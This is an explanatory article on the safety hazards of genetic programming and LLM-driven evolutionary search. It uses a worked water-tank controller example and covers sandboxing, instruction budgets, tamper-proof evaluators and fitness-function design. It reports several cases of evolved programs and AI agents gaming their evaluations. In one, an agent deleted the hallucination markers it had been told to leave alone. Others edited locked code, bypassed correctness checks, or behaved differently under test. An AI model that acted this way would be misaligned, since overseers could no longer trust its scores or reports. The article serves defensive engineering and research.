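# Safety hazards of genetic programming and evolutionary computation, and how to manage them

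## How evolutionary search makes programs, and where danger enters

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods that imitate natural selection. A computer keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and makes new candidates by varying the better ones. In genetic programming (GP), the candidates are executable programs, which the computer scores by running them. Alan Turing wrote of "genetical or evolutionary search" in 1948, but *Genetic Programming* (McDermott and O'Reilly, 2012) credits John Koza, whose book on the subject appeared in 1992, with founding the modern field. Engineers have since evolved antennas, factory schedules, analogue circuits and repairs to faulty C programs. In the newest systems, a large language model (LLM) writes the variations.

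In evolutionary search, the designer writes a scoring rule, called the fitness function, instead of the program itself. The search then returns the program that scored best. Most of the method's hazards follow from this, and most remedies involve checking at some stage for something the score left out.

### A tank to control

An invented example, small enough to check by hand, will serve at every later stage of the work. Water flows into a tank and leaves through a valve. The level h, in metres, changes at each time step according to

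h′ = h + 0.1(q − 1.2u)

where h′ is the level one step later, q is the inflow, which varies between 0 and 1 and which nobody controls, and u is the valve opening, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). An evolved program sets u, which makes it an evolved controller. The aim is to keep the level near 1.5 m, and the level must never pass 2 m.

A tank at 1.5 m reaches the limit in five steps if the valve is shut and the inflow is at its maximum. If the valve is fully open, the level falls by at least 0.02 m per step, whatever the inflow. A safe controller therefore exists, and any overflow from a sensible starting level is caused by the program.

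### The loop

The designer first chooses the language in which programs will be written. A GP program is usually a tree whose inner nodes are functions and whose leaves (the terminals) are inputs and constants. For the tank, the functions might be +, − and ×, and the terminals might be h, q and random numbers. The simulator clips the tree's value to between 0 and 1 and uses it as the valve opening. Since the search will join pieces of programs arbitrarily, every function has to accept any value that another function or a terminal can produce.

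The run starts from random trees. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) advises a population of at least 500. The evaluator, which is the software or apparatus that scores the programs, runs each one on a set of fitness cases. A fitness case is one input or situation, here a starting level and a pattern of inflow. The fitness function turns the program's behaviour on all the cases into a number.

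Selection then picks the parents. The most common method is tournament selection, in which the computer draws a few programs at random and keeps the one with the best score, so even an average program has some chance of becoming a parent. Crossover makes a child from two parents by picking a random node in each and replacing the part of the first tree below its node with a copy of the part below the second tree's node. Mutation cuts a tree at a random node and grows a new random piece there. Traditionally, crossover makes about 90% of the children, mutation makes about 1%, and the rest are plain copies, though Poli and colleagues report that an even mixture of crossover and mutation also works.

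Here is one crossover for the tank. Crossover replaces the bracketed node in parent A with the whole tree from parent B.

```
 Parent A              Parent B           Child
 q + (h − 1.5)         0.8 × q            (0.8 × q) + (h − 1.5)

      +                   ×                       +
     / \                 / \                    /   \
   [q]  −              0.8  q                  ×     −
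       / \                                    / \   / \
      h  1.5                                0.8  q h  1.5
```

In the last step, replacement, the children either replace the whole old population at once or enter a few at a time, replacing old or weak programs. The computer repeats the cycle for tens of generations, or until a program is good enough, and returns the best one it has found.

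Suppose each program's score is the average distance of the tank's level from 1.5 m over twenty steps, starting at 1.5 m with full inflow. Parent A scores 0.110 m, parent B 0.042 m and the child 0.022 m (lower is better). The child is a real improvement, and holds the level at about 1.53 m indefinitely. The ranking of the parents is more worrying, because parent B will eventually flood the room. Under parent A, the level falls to 1.33 m but, from this start, never rises above 1.5 m. Parent B opens the valve slightly too little, so the level climbs 4 mm at every step, reaches 2 m after 125 steps and keeps rising. Selection still favors parent B over parent A because the test stops at step twenty, when parent B's level is 1.58 m.

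None of this affects which parts crossover swaps. If it had replaced the leaf h in parent A with the leaf q from parent B, the child would have been 2q − 1.5, a valid program that keeps the valve shut at half inflow, so the water in the tank rises from 1.5 m to the limit in ten steps.

### What evolves besides trees

In linear GP, the program is a list of instructions that read and write registers. In McDermott and O’Reilly's three-line example, the first instruction puts x₀ + x₁ in register r₀, the second puts twice r₀ in r₁, and the third puts r₁ × r₁ in r₀. The output is whatever r₀ holds at the end, here 4(x₀ + x₁)². An extra instruction that wrote to a third register, r₂, would not affect the output if no later instruction read r₂. Linear GP explicitly allows such ineffective code, some of which is called introns. Some systems evolve machine code, which runs directly on the processor.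 This saves a lot of time, but it removes the interpreter that might have stopped a bad instruction.

Neural networks can evolve too. Each candidate is a list of connection weights, and in some methods the wiring also changes. For circuits, the candidate is usually a program that, when run, builds the circuit by inserting transistors, capacitors and resistors. Poli and colleagues compare this process to an egg growing into a chicken.

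Ordinary source code was for a long time the awkward case, because the space of possible edits is so large. GenProg, a bug-fixing system that McDermott and O’Reilly describe, coped by copying or deleting whole lines of C, and only lines that a failing test had exercised. A language model can do much more than that. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, set out how LLM-driven program evolution works in Google DeepMind's system of that name, which Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* now presents to customers as an agent for improving working code:

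1. The user supplies a complete program, however crude, marks the blocks that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores.
2. The system draws a parent program from a database of past attempts, along with several others as inspiration, and puts their code and scores into a prompt.
3. The language model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and the text to put in its place.
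4. The system applies the edits and runs the child through the evaluator, often on easy tests first so that hopeless candidates cost little.
5. The child goes into the database with its scores. The database favours good programs but deliberately keeps varied ones.

AlphaEvolve combines material from several ancestors by including it in the prompt used to generate the child, rather than through traditional crossover. Its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved a single Python function of ten or twenty lines and needed millions of samples from the model. AlphaEvolve handles files of hundreds of lines with thousands of samples. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, where the best method of this kind had needed 49 for 56 years.

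The larger edits can make exploits (ways of scoring well without doing what the designer wanted) easier to find. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) contrast the small mechanical changes of classical GP with the large, coherent, goal-directed ones that a language model makes. Random crossover is unlikely to produce an exploit that needs several coordinated changes, but a model may produce it in a single edit. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that exploits in systems code became more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite a whole file instead of making limited edits. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues about an evolved program that located the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make it easier to match.

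### How the hazards differ from those of other software

Crossover and mutation can produce child programs of any size. By contrast, a human programmer has to put effort into every line, and someone who trains a neural network by gradient descent (adjusting the weights step by step in the direction that reduces error) normally fixes the number of weights beforehand. Because a program tree could in principle grow without end, practitioners cap its size. Even below the cap, programs tend to bloat, which means they grow without a significant gain in fitness. The extra code makes it harder to see what the working part does.

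Selection uses only the score. Poli and colleagues call the fitness function the primary, and often the sole, statement of what the user wants. A person programming the tank's valve would use a lot of knowledge that nobody had written down, starting with the fact that water on the floor is bad. The twenty-step score includes none of this knowledge, and writing it down is hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions.

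Reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error on a numerical reward, shares this weakness. Dharna and colleagues describe a controller trained this way that held the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor steady by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose. The physicists asked the team never to do it again, because the mechanical strain might have broken the machine. Evolutionary search allows a wider choice of evaluator because it needs only a score, not a gradient. The score can come from a simulator, a test suite or a physical apparatus, and a program can score as well by exploiting a defect in any of these as by doing its task well.

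Inheritance is a more distinctive danger, because a program with a successful exploit becomes a parent and can pass the exploit on. Tournament selection slows the spread but does not stop it. It considers only which program is better, not by how much, so one extremely high score cannot swamp the next generation at once. Suppose one program in 500 carries an unbeatable exploit, each tournament draws four programs, and children inherit the exploit intact. If a share p of the population carries it now, the share in the next generation is 1 − (1 − p)⁴. Starting from one in 500, the share rises to roughly 0.8%, 3%, 12%, 40% and 87% over five generations, and to more than 99% in the sixth. Crossover and mutation will break some of the copies, so a real takeover takes longer.

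Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, found a scoring exploit in the records of LLM-driven runs. The task was to schedule 300 database transactions for the highest throughput, and the winning program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them. In the worst run, the 69 best distinct programs all used this exploit, and over a third of all candidates scored at its level. Under one of the three search methods, however, all forty winners scheduled every transaction. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, guard against such exploits by having a separate agent inspect each candidate and by not using suspect ones as parents.

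Oved and colleagues tested whether inheritance helps when a language model writes the programs. They compared evolution with asking the model for many independent programs, giving each approach the same number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and removing the exploits they had identified. Evolution did better by 5% or less on 12 of 15 pairings of task and method, and by 23 to 28% on the other three, all on the same geometry problem. It was still improving when the comparison stopped, so these margins probably understate its advantage. A team whose problem resembles those in the twelve pairings could sample programs independently instead of evolving them and lose little. It would still have to check for exploits, which also turn up among independent samples.

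Finally, an evolved program has no author who can explain it. An investigator can ask a programmer why they wrote a line, but an evolved line is there because its ancestors scored well or because it did no harm. A gradient-trained network has no such author either, and is usually harder to read. LLM-driven evolution is a partial exception, because the model writes ordinary code and often gives a reason for each edit. Mathematicians have learned new facts by reading FunSearch's programs. But the model's reasons are also generated text and can be wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which misleading comments in generated code led an AI judge to grade the comments instead of the code.

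### Five safety problems, and an open question

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, related the hazards of evolutionary search to five problems that Dario Amodei and colleagues described for machine learning in 2016. Negative side effects are harms that the fitness function fails to penalise, as when a robot breaks a vase on the way to its goal. Reward hacking is high fitness without the intended result. For example, Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for moving forward and got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Scalable oversight is the problem of combining proxy scores that are easy to compute with accurate ones that are harder to obtain, such as those from human inspection. Safe exploration concerns damage during the search itself, since a random mutation of a safe controller may be unsafe. Robustness to distributional shift concerns situations that never arose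 in training. Evolutionary robotics is weak in this area because experimenters often test a controller only in the situations in which it evolved. Lehman observed that most evolutionary experiments avoid these problems by design, because their simulated worlds contain almost nothing that could be damaged. He left open whether evolution raises different safety problems from other machine learning, given that it follows no formal gradient and some forms pursue no explicit objective.

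The answer to Lehman's question now looks like no, at least for reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues, including Lehman, compared cases from evolution and reinforcement learning and found much the same tricks in both. Reinforcement learning later produced something close to Sims's falling bodies. An evolutionary method produced a six-legged robot that moved upside down without using its feet, and reinforcement learning produced a humanoid that travelled on its hips. These anecdotes were collected because they were surprising, so they can show that reward hacking occurs with both methods, but not how often. The part of Lehman's question about evolution without an explicit objective remains open.

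### The order of the work

The safety work on an evolved controller follows the order in which the hazards arise. Engineers start with containment, because the first generation consists of random programs and the computer will run all of them. Before the search begins in earnest, the designer also writes the fitness function and limits program size. Programs can be scored in a simulator, which is cheap and can't damage equipment but never quite matches the real machine (the difference is called the reality gap), or on the hardware itself. Once the search has produced a winner, engineers read it, test it on cases that never influenced selection, and prove what they can. For the tank, they need to prove that the level never passes 2 m. Finally, they let the program control a real valve, with a simple, separately checked guard ready to open it.

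## Running unread programs safely during the search

A modest run of 500 programs over 50 generations executes 25,000 programs that nobody has read. Most are just bad at the task, but some can harm the computer that runs them. A program may loop forever, so the evaluator never gets to the next candidate. It may use up the memory and crash the evaluator and everything else running on the machine. If the language has commands for files, networks or devices, a random change can delete a folder or open a real valve.

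The programming language determines how much of this can happen. The tank's programs contain only +, −, ×, two inputs and constants. The computer visits each node of the tree once, so a tree with 99 nodes takes 99 steps. No program built from these parts can open a file. Ordinary Python, which language models usually edit, offers no such protection, and neither does machine code.

### How often random programs halt

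Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will halt. Researchers can still estimate the share of random programs that halt, which is small in a language with jumps. In *The Halting Probability in von Neumann Architectures*, Langdon and Poli (2006) studied T7, a simple machine language with seven instructions: one addition, four kinds of copying, a jump, and a conditional jump. As Poli and colleagues summarise the theory, a random program of length L halts with a probability of order 1/√L, and the programs that do halt execute on the order of √L instructions.

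For L = 10,000, the square root is 100, so about 1% of the programs halt, after roughly 100 instructions. The true figures may be a few times larger or smaller, because "of order" leaves out a constant factor. In a first generation of 500 such programs, about five would halt and the rest would run until something stopped them.

A rough argument shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a program of L instructions halts only by running past its last instruction, and every jump lands at a random place. A jump to an instruction that the program has already executed usually starts a loop. After k jumps, the program has executed a number of instructions proportional to k, so the next jump lands on one of them with a probability of order k/L. Summed over the first k jumps, this is of order k²/L, so a loop becomes likely after about √L jumps. Each jump also has a chance of order 1/L of landing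 close enough to the end to run off it. Over √L jumps, the chance of halting is therefore of order √L × 1/L = 1/√L. The argument is not exact, because a program can return to an instruction with different values in memory and take the other branch, but Poli and colleagues report that experiments confirmed the theory.

The discussion so far applies to random programs. If looping programs score badly, selection will soon favour programs that halt. But in any generation, crossover can give an existing jump instruction a new target, which may create an endless loop, so the protection has to stay on for the whole run.

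### Limits on steps and memory

The usual protection is an instruction budget, where the interpreter counts the instructions a program runs and stops it at a limit. The halting results suggest that a fairly small budget cuts off few programs that would have halted. If halting programs of length 10,000 run for 100 instructions on average, at most 1% of them can run for 10,000 or more, since a larger share would push the average above 100. Calude and Stay (2008) proved more generally that, for any whole number k, one can compute a time T such that a program of a given length still running at T has a probability below 2⁻ᵏ of ever halting. With k = 10, that probability is below one in a thousand. The task often sets a tighter limit. A tank controller, for example, has to produce a valve opening at every time step, so a program that misses the deadline is useless even if it would eventually have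 halted.

A program's instruction count is the same on every run, but its running time depends on what else the computer is doing, so the same program may pass a clock limit on one run and fail it on the next. However, a clock limit catches a single slow operation, such as waiting for a network reply, that an instruction count would miss. Many systems need both limits, as well as a cap on memory.

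The evaluator must also score any program it stops. If the tank's evaluator sets the average error to zero at the start and a program fails before the first step, the program may receive a perfect score. A safer evaluator marks the program as invalid and bars it from selection. Alternatively, the evaluator can read whatever value is in the output register when the budget runs out, so that even a looping program gives an answer. Changing the budget later may then change what the controller does.

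### Restricting the language

Leaving the dangerous commands out is simpler. This is why classical GP mostly does without loops and memory, and why the tank's programs can't hang. But it also rules out some useful programs. For example, a tree of +, − and × cannot average the last ten inflows. The designer can supply that average as an extra input, or allow loops with a fixed maximum number of iterations, but must think of this beforehand.

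Typed languages are more selective. Each function declares what kinds of value it accepts and returns, and crossover may exchange two pieces only if their kinds match. This keeps a number from ending up where a file name belongs. Types can also exclude good programs, even when the rules seem sensible. If the designer of the tank's language declares h a length and q a flow, and forbids adding one to the other, this rules out the best program so far, (0.8 × q) + (h − 1.5). The designer would then have to provide a function that converts an error in the level into a valve opening.

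In grammar-based GP, a set of rules defines which programs the search can build. A grammar can guarantee strong properties. For the tank, it could force every program to take the form "if h is above 1.8, open the valve fully; otherwise, …" and let evolution fill in the rest. The level can rise by at most 0.1 m per step and always falls when the valve is fully open, so no program in this language can take a simulated tank from below 1.8 m to above 1.9 m. However, crossover and mutation have to respect the grammar, and a mistake in the grammar affects every program.

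### A virtual machine: Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray wanted an unrestricted language. His programs had to copy themselves, compete for space and evolve without a fitness function. On a real computer, such programs would come close to the definition of a virus. About a year after the Internet Worm of November 1988 showed how far a self-copying program could spread, Christopher Langton and Doyne Farmer at Los Alamos suggested confining Ray's programs to a simulated computer.

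Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes Tierra, a virtual machine (a program that imitates a computer with its own processor, memory and machine language). Since no real machine runs that language, the real computer treats an evolved program only as data, and Ray compares the danger to that of a text file in a word processor. Most runs used a 60,000-byte block of memory, which Ray called the soup. He put a single hand-written ancestor of 80 instructions into it. Each program had its own processor, and the processors took turns running for a short slice of time, so a looping program could not stop the others. A program could write only within its own block of memory.

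Ray's most urgent reason for using a virtual machine was confinement, but he also chose it because it can move to new hardware and can have a language that survives mutation. A random change to real machine code almost always produces a program that doesn't work. Ray's language had 32 instructions, each five bits long, so every pattern of five bits was a valid instruction. Programs run more slowly on a virtual machine because the real processor has to execute many instructions for each virtual one.

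Tierra protected the real computer, but its programs still exploited one another. Some evolved into parasites, short programs that had lost their own copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. They could do this because programs were barred from writing to each other's memory but not from executing the code there. Ray had expected something of the kind, and wrote that evolving programs would exploit the features of the operating system. This was the point of his experiment, but for an engineer it is a warning that a virtual machine confines programs only as tightly as its instructions allow. Python also runs on a virtual machine, but Python programs can open files and network connections, so the virtual machine alone does not confine them.

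### Isolating the process

When the candidates are Python or C programs, the operating system has to confine them. The evaluator starts each candidate as a separate process with a limit on time and memory, no network connection, and access only to a temporary folder. If the process crashes, the evaluator goes on to the next candidate. The machine should not have the driver for a real valve installed.

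*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes precautions of this sort for a system that evolves coding agents. Each agent is a language model together with the tools and Python code that direct its work. The agent edits its own Python code, and the system tests the new version on programming problems. Every agent ran in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with a strict time limit and limited network access, and the system kept a record of every change. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. This is reassuring about the agents, but it is little evidence of the sandbox's strength, since no agent seems to have tried to escape.

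How much isolation slows the search depends on how long scoring takes. If a fresh process takes a tenth of a second to start, starting one for each of 25,000 programs adds 42 minutes, while the twenty-step test of a tank controller takes at most a few milliseconds per program. Running many candidates in the same worker process, and replacing it when it fails, reduces the delay, but a candidate may leave behind changes that affect the next. LLM-driven evolution rarely faces this choice. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) evolves kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors, and compiling each one takes at least a minute, so a tenth of a second for isolation makes no practical difference.

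### Programs that interfere with their own scoring

A sandbox protects the computer, but programs inside it may still be able to tamper with their scores. If a program can modify the code or data that produce its score, some change to them will raise the score, and selection will favor programs that make that change, without any intent to cheat. Even if the fitness function is sensible, the score then no longer measures what the program did.

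A language model stores data about each token of its prompt in a key-value cache, which can take up more memory than the model. Engineers therefore use eviction policies, rules that choose which tokens' data to discard. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evolved such policies with OpenEvolve, a system in the style of AlphaEvolve. Each candidate received a budget and returned a list of the tokens to keep. The fitness function measured how well the language model then performed on RULER, a set of 13 long-prompt tasks.

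Two runs produced policies that scored 95.6 while apparently discarding 88% of the cache, compared with 95.7 for the model with the whole cache. This looked too good, and when Poudel and colleagues inspected the output, they found that both policies kept every token. The original code rearranged the token numbers so that the best came last, then cut the list to the number of tokens the budget allowed. With six tokens and a budget of two, for example, it might produce the order 4, 1, 6, 3, 2, 5 and keep only 2 and 5. The language model's edit had dropped the cut, so the policy returned the whole list, and the evaluator never compared the list's length with the budget. With the cut restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, both below the 70.6 scored by the best hand-designed method in the comparison.

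In a longer run, Poudel and colleagues put the selection step outside the part of the file that the model could change and marked the boundary with comments. At iteration 1,073 the run had a working policy that scored 90.7 at a slightly milder compression. At iteration 1,264 a new best program scored 95.6, but an edit had removed the same cut, this time from the code that was supposed to be locked. The search then discarded the working policy. OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention the markers, and the code that applied the edits did not enforce them. Another edit outside the boundary had already reduced a data structure from 22 fields to 5. The cause is clear enough, but the study cannot show how often this happens because only one of three planned long runs finished.

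**The AI CUDA Engineer.** In February 2025 Sakana AI announced a system that used a language model and evolution to write faster kernels, and claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. Outside testers could not reproduce the gains. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company admitted its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator, which sometimes let it bypass the correctness check. Sakana described these cases as a small percentage and strengthened the evaluator. Even a small percentage is enough to spoil a search for speed, because a kernel that skips the computation will usually run faster than a correct one.

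Later in 2025 Lange and colleagues, most of them at Sakana, ran a new version of the method on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the usual benchmark for such systems. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 when they removed the nearly 90 tasks they judged open to exploitation. Not all of the drop reflects cheating, since many of these tasks had a slow reference program that was easy to beat. A few extreme results also raise the average considerably. One kernel ran 123 times faster than the reference because the task's answer reduced to the number 1, which the kernel returned without calculating anything. That result alone adds about 0.6 to the average over 200 tasks.

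Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix a fault in the language model behind the agents. When its prompt contained a long history, the model sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. The agent's code inserted special markers whenever it really used a tool. The scoring program, which gave a top score of 2, counted a hallucination if those markers appeared in the model's own text.

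One agent scored 2 after two modifications. It had removed the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the scoring program found no sign of hallucination even though the fault remained. Another agent scored 1.67 legitimately. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they report, without giving figures, that such exploits were more frequent when the functions were visible. Hiding the functions was evidently not enough, because they relied on evidence that the agent's own code produced.

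### Four rules for the evaluator

The first rule is to score candidates in a separate process. For the tank, the evaluator runs the simulator, sends h and q to the candidate, and receives a valve opening. The candidate never holds the record of past levels, the correct answers or the score. This would have kept the FunSearch program from altering the correct answer in memory. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an outside process could have run the tool calls and kept its own log, leaving the agent no markers to remove.

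The evaluator should also check every rule that the output has to obey before it calculates a score. Poudel and colleagues now require token-by-token policies to return exactly as many tokens as the budget allows, with no repeats and none from outside the prompt. A program that breaks any of these rules is invalid, however well it scores. The length check alone would have caught both of their failures. Even the tank needs such a check. If a tree multiplies large numbers until they become infinite and then subtracts one infinity from another, the result is the special value "not a number". Any greater-than or less-than comparison with this value is false, so if it gets into the simulated level, the test "is the level above 2 m?" will never detect an overflow.

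A language model can help check programs but should not make the final decision. Lange and colleagues tuned three model-based checkers on balanced sets of 30 kernels, where guessing would be right half the time. The checkers were right about 82% of the time on compilation errors, 80% on memory errors and 73% on numerical errors. That is accurate enough to save processor time by filtering out weak candidates early, but if a search tries thousands of programs, a checker that is wrong on a quarter of them will accept some faulty ones.

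Software should enforce the limits on what an edit can change, either by rejecting any edit that touches text outside the permitted region or by inserting the candidate's block into a fresh copy of the locked code each time. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) follows this rule in a workflow where agents may change only the kernel, while the test program, data and reference solution stay fixed. Poudel and colleagues also recommend a model with stronger reasoning because they consider it more likely to respect a boundary that nothing enforces. They did not test this, and rejecting the edit is more reliable. Even with the file locked, the candidate should run in a separate process, because a running Python program can replace functions in memory without changing the file.

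Finally, somebody should recompute the winner's score independently, using different code, starting from a clean copy and measuring the result directly, for instance by counting the tokens that remain. Running the same evaluator again is not enough, because it can repeat the same error. In the cache study, the full benchmark produced the false 95.6 because, like the small samples used during the search, it trusted the policy to keep to its budget. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies a similar idea to thousands of runs, judging the code on a set of real tasks that the agents could not use. Outsiders made an independent check for Sakana after the announcement. For the tank, a second engineer could write another simulator from the equation and compare the levels step by step. This would expose a fault in the first simulator, but if both used the twenty-step test, they would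 still rank parent B above parent A.

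## Writing a fitness function that rewards the right behaviour

A tamper-proof evaluator can still reward the wrong program. When parent B outscored parent A, the simulator worked and the evaluator calculated the score correctly. The problem was the fitness function, which stopped counting at step twenty, long before the flood.

Fitness functions go wrong in three main ways. Some leave out a harm, so a program can do its task while damaging something else. Some give high scores to programs that don't do the task at all. Others average over many trials, which can hide a rare disaster. All three can happen with the tank.

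### Three faults on the tank

After clipping, the program 100 × (h − 1.5) shuts the valve when the level is at or below 1.5 m and opens it fully when the level is at least a centimetre higher. At full inflow, the level jumps to 1.6 m, falls back to 1.5 m over five steps and jumps again. The average error is about 0.05 m, half that of parent A. But the valve slams shut every six steps, which in a real pipe causes pressure surges and valve wear that the score doesn't include.

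The designer could add a penalty for moving the valve, but only after thinking of it. Lehman considers it unrealistic to anticipate every harmful side effect, and mentions two more general ideas from machine learning. One is to penalise any change to the surroundings, and the other is to stop optimising once the result is good enough, since side effects may often come from extreme optimisation. Neither would help much here, because a tank controller has to change its surroundings, and the slamming program would pass a "good enough" threshold of 0.06 m.

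Suppose the designer averages the difference between the level and 1.5 m but forgets to drop the minus signs. A controller that lets the level swing between 1.1 m and 1.9 m then scores close to zero, which is nearly perfect, because the highs cancel the lows. This is an exploit, as is Lehman's example of a cleaning robot that earns a reward for each mess it cleans and so learns to make messes. People respond to incentives in much the same way. When a French colonial programme in Hanoi tried to exterminate rats by paying for their tails, residents began to farm rats.

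Averaging is harder to spot as a fault, because every part of the score may be sensible. Suppose the designer tests two new controllers, A and B (unrelated to the parents of the same names), on 100 trials with different inflows. Controller A has an average error of 0.05 m in every trial. Controller B has 0.02 m in 99 trials and 0.8 m in the remaining one, where the tank overflows and the simulated level keeps rising. B's overall score is

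(99 × 0.02 + 0.8) / 100 = 0.0278

or about 0.028 m, so B beats A easily.

Under this score, no overflow in a single trial could put B behind A. A would rank higher only if B's average error in its bad trial exceeded 3.02 m. In a twenty-step trial that starts at 1.5 m, the worst possible overflow, with the valve shut and the inflow at its maximum, gives an average error of only 1.05 m.

The figures in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) show the same effect in a real system. Kramár and colleagues built probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their main measure is a weighted average of error rates on nine sets of prompts. Because attacks are rare, false alarms on ordinary requests count ten times as much as missed attacks. One standard probe had an average error of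 3.5% although it missed 88% of the attacks placed in very long prompts. Another missed only 0.4% of those attacks, but its average error was 5.4%, mainly because it raised more false alarms on long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues also report all nine rates separately, but a search that used only the average would select the first probe.

### Sims's creatures and Ofria's organisms

Researchers in evolutionary computation have known about exploits for decades, but mostly from conversation. Lehman explains that experimenters usually repair a bad fitness function before running the experiment they publish, so the failure never appears in print. Lehman and many colleagues therefore gathered first-hand accounts in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

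Karl Sims's falling creatures are among the best-known examples of a fitness function rewarding the wrong behaviour. The creatures, virtual bodies made of jointed blocks, were scored on distance and could gain it by toppling over, just as a 10 m pole that falls flat moves its centre about 5 m horizontally. Some also somersaulted forward. To prevent this, Sims gave each creature time to collapse before scoring began.

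*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes an experiment by Charles Ofria in Avida, a system of self-copying programs inspired by Tierra. Ofria wanted to study mutation while preventing the organisms from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when those inputs appeared.

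Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main population. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Some organisms now randomly skipped the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that skipped them half the time had an even chance of looking slow during the test, and could still replicate quickly afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates in the main population and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

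Ofria's filter deleted organisms that replicated quickly in the test environment. Those that replicated quickly only outside it survived and multiplied, though they had no awareness of being tested. Any filter on candidates can select for ones that evade it in this way, including a filter meant to catch exploits.

### Exploits when a language model writes the programs

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes a study in which eleven mathematicians ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Exploits were frequent, although the study gives no rate. One participant's run produced a new type of list with its own length function, which Python permits. An evaluator that calls this function gets whatever number the candidate's code returns, so it should instead copy the items into an ordinary list and count them there.

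To catch such tricks early, the AlphaEvolve team added a critique agent, a language model that reviews an experiment before it starts. The agent's prompt describes patterns that had led to exploits. Users could also run a short local test of the evaluation function and look at the results. The agent caught common exploits beforehand, but others still emerged during the runs, and one participant said that runs that seemed to be doing well were often cheating. The study does not report how many exploits the agent caught or missed, and the Google DeepMind team acknowledges that the evidence for such aids is limited.

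One conversation in the study shows why designers cannot simply write a stricter score. A participant wanted the smallest number of hyperplanes (flat surfaces in higher dimensions) that together cut every edge of a shape. When only complete solutions earned credit, the search found the easy answers quickly but then had too little guidance, because near misses and hopeless attempts scored the same. Credit for cutting most of the edges would guide the search, but the participant warned that a 99% solution might look nothing like a complete one. The team suggested partial credit with a heavy penalty for missed edges. Partial credit makes the search possible, but the score then no longer measures exactly what the mathematician wants. Participants therefore added other measures as a check, such as the best score among solutions with no violations.

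A program may also score well by luck. A probe's error depends partly on the random numbers with which its training starts. When Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 probe designs, they concluded that much of the large early improvement came from lucky starts. If 2,500 designs are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise, the best of them will look about 3.5 standard deviations better than it is. Kramár and colleagues reduced the noise by training each design several times, although halving it takes four trainings per design. The search still closed about half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible probe.

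They had a different problem when they evolved prompts that trick a language model into giving harmful answers, which they needed to test the probes. Some runs produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, and the evaluator counted the missing answers as successes. Counting them as failures reduced the problem. They now advise starting with small runs, tracking measures that the search is not optimising, and finding out why those measures lag before moving to a larger run.

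When a language model supplies part of the score, the search can exploit that model's mistakes. ACES (Pourcel and colleagues, 2024) generates programming puzzles and has a language model label each one with the skills needed to solve it. The aim is a varied collection, so puzzles with unusual sets of labels are valuable. Dharna and colleagues cite this work as a case of language models manipulating a labelling system to raise their apparent performance. This can happen whenever the labeller relies on a puzzle's description instead of the skills its solution requires. Running the code would show whether the puzzle has a solution, but not whether the labels are right.

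In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) obtained a perfect safety score that meant very little. They evolved harnesses (the prompts, tools and control code around a language model) for a coding agent. Unit tests checked whether the agent's code worked, and a known attack checked whether it was secure. Before evolution, the agent passed both checks on 46.7% of thirty tasks. In one variant, the model that proposed changes could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any child harness that passed at least as many unit tests as its parent. This variant scored 100% on both measures.

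Yu and colleagues inspected the winner's work and found that the code was not secure. Nothing had escaped the sandbox or altered the scoring files. They blame the acceptance rule, which used scores from the same tasks the model was optimising against. They do not say how many of the thirty programs were insecure, so the case shows that insecure code can get a perfect score, but not how bad that code was.

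### Hard constraints and worst cases

For controller B, the simplest remedy is a hard constraint that makes a program invalid if it lets the level pass 2 m in any trial, however good its average. The constraint has to be combined with an ordinary score, because a program could satisfy it by holding the valve fully open and draining the tank.

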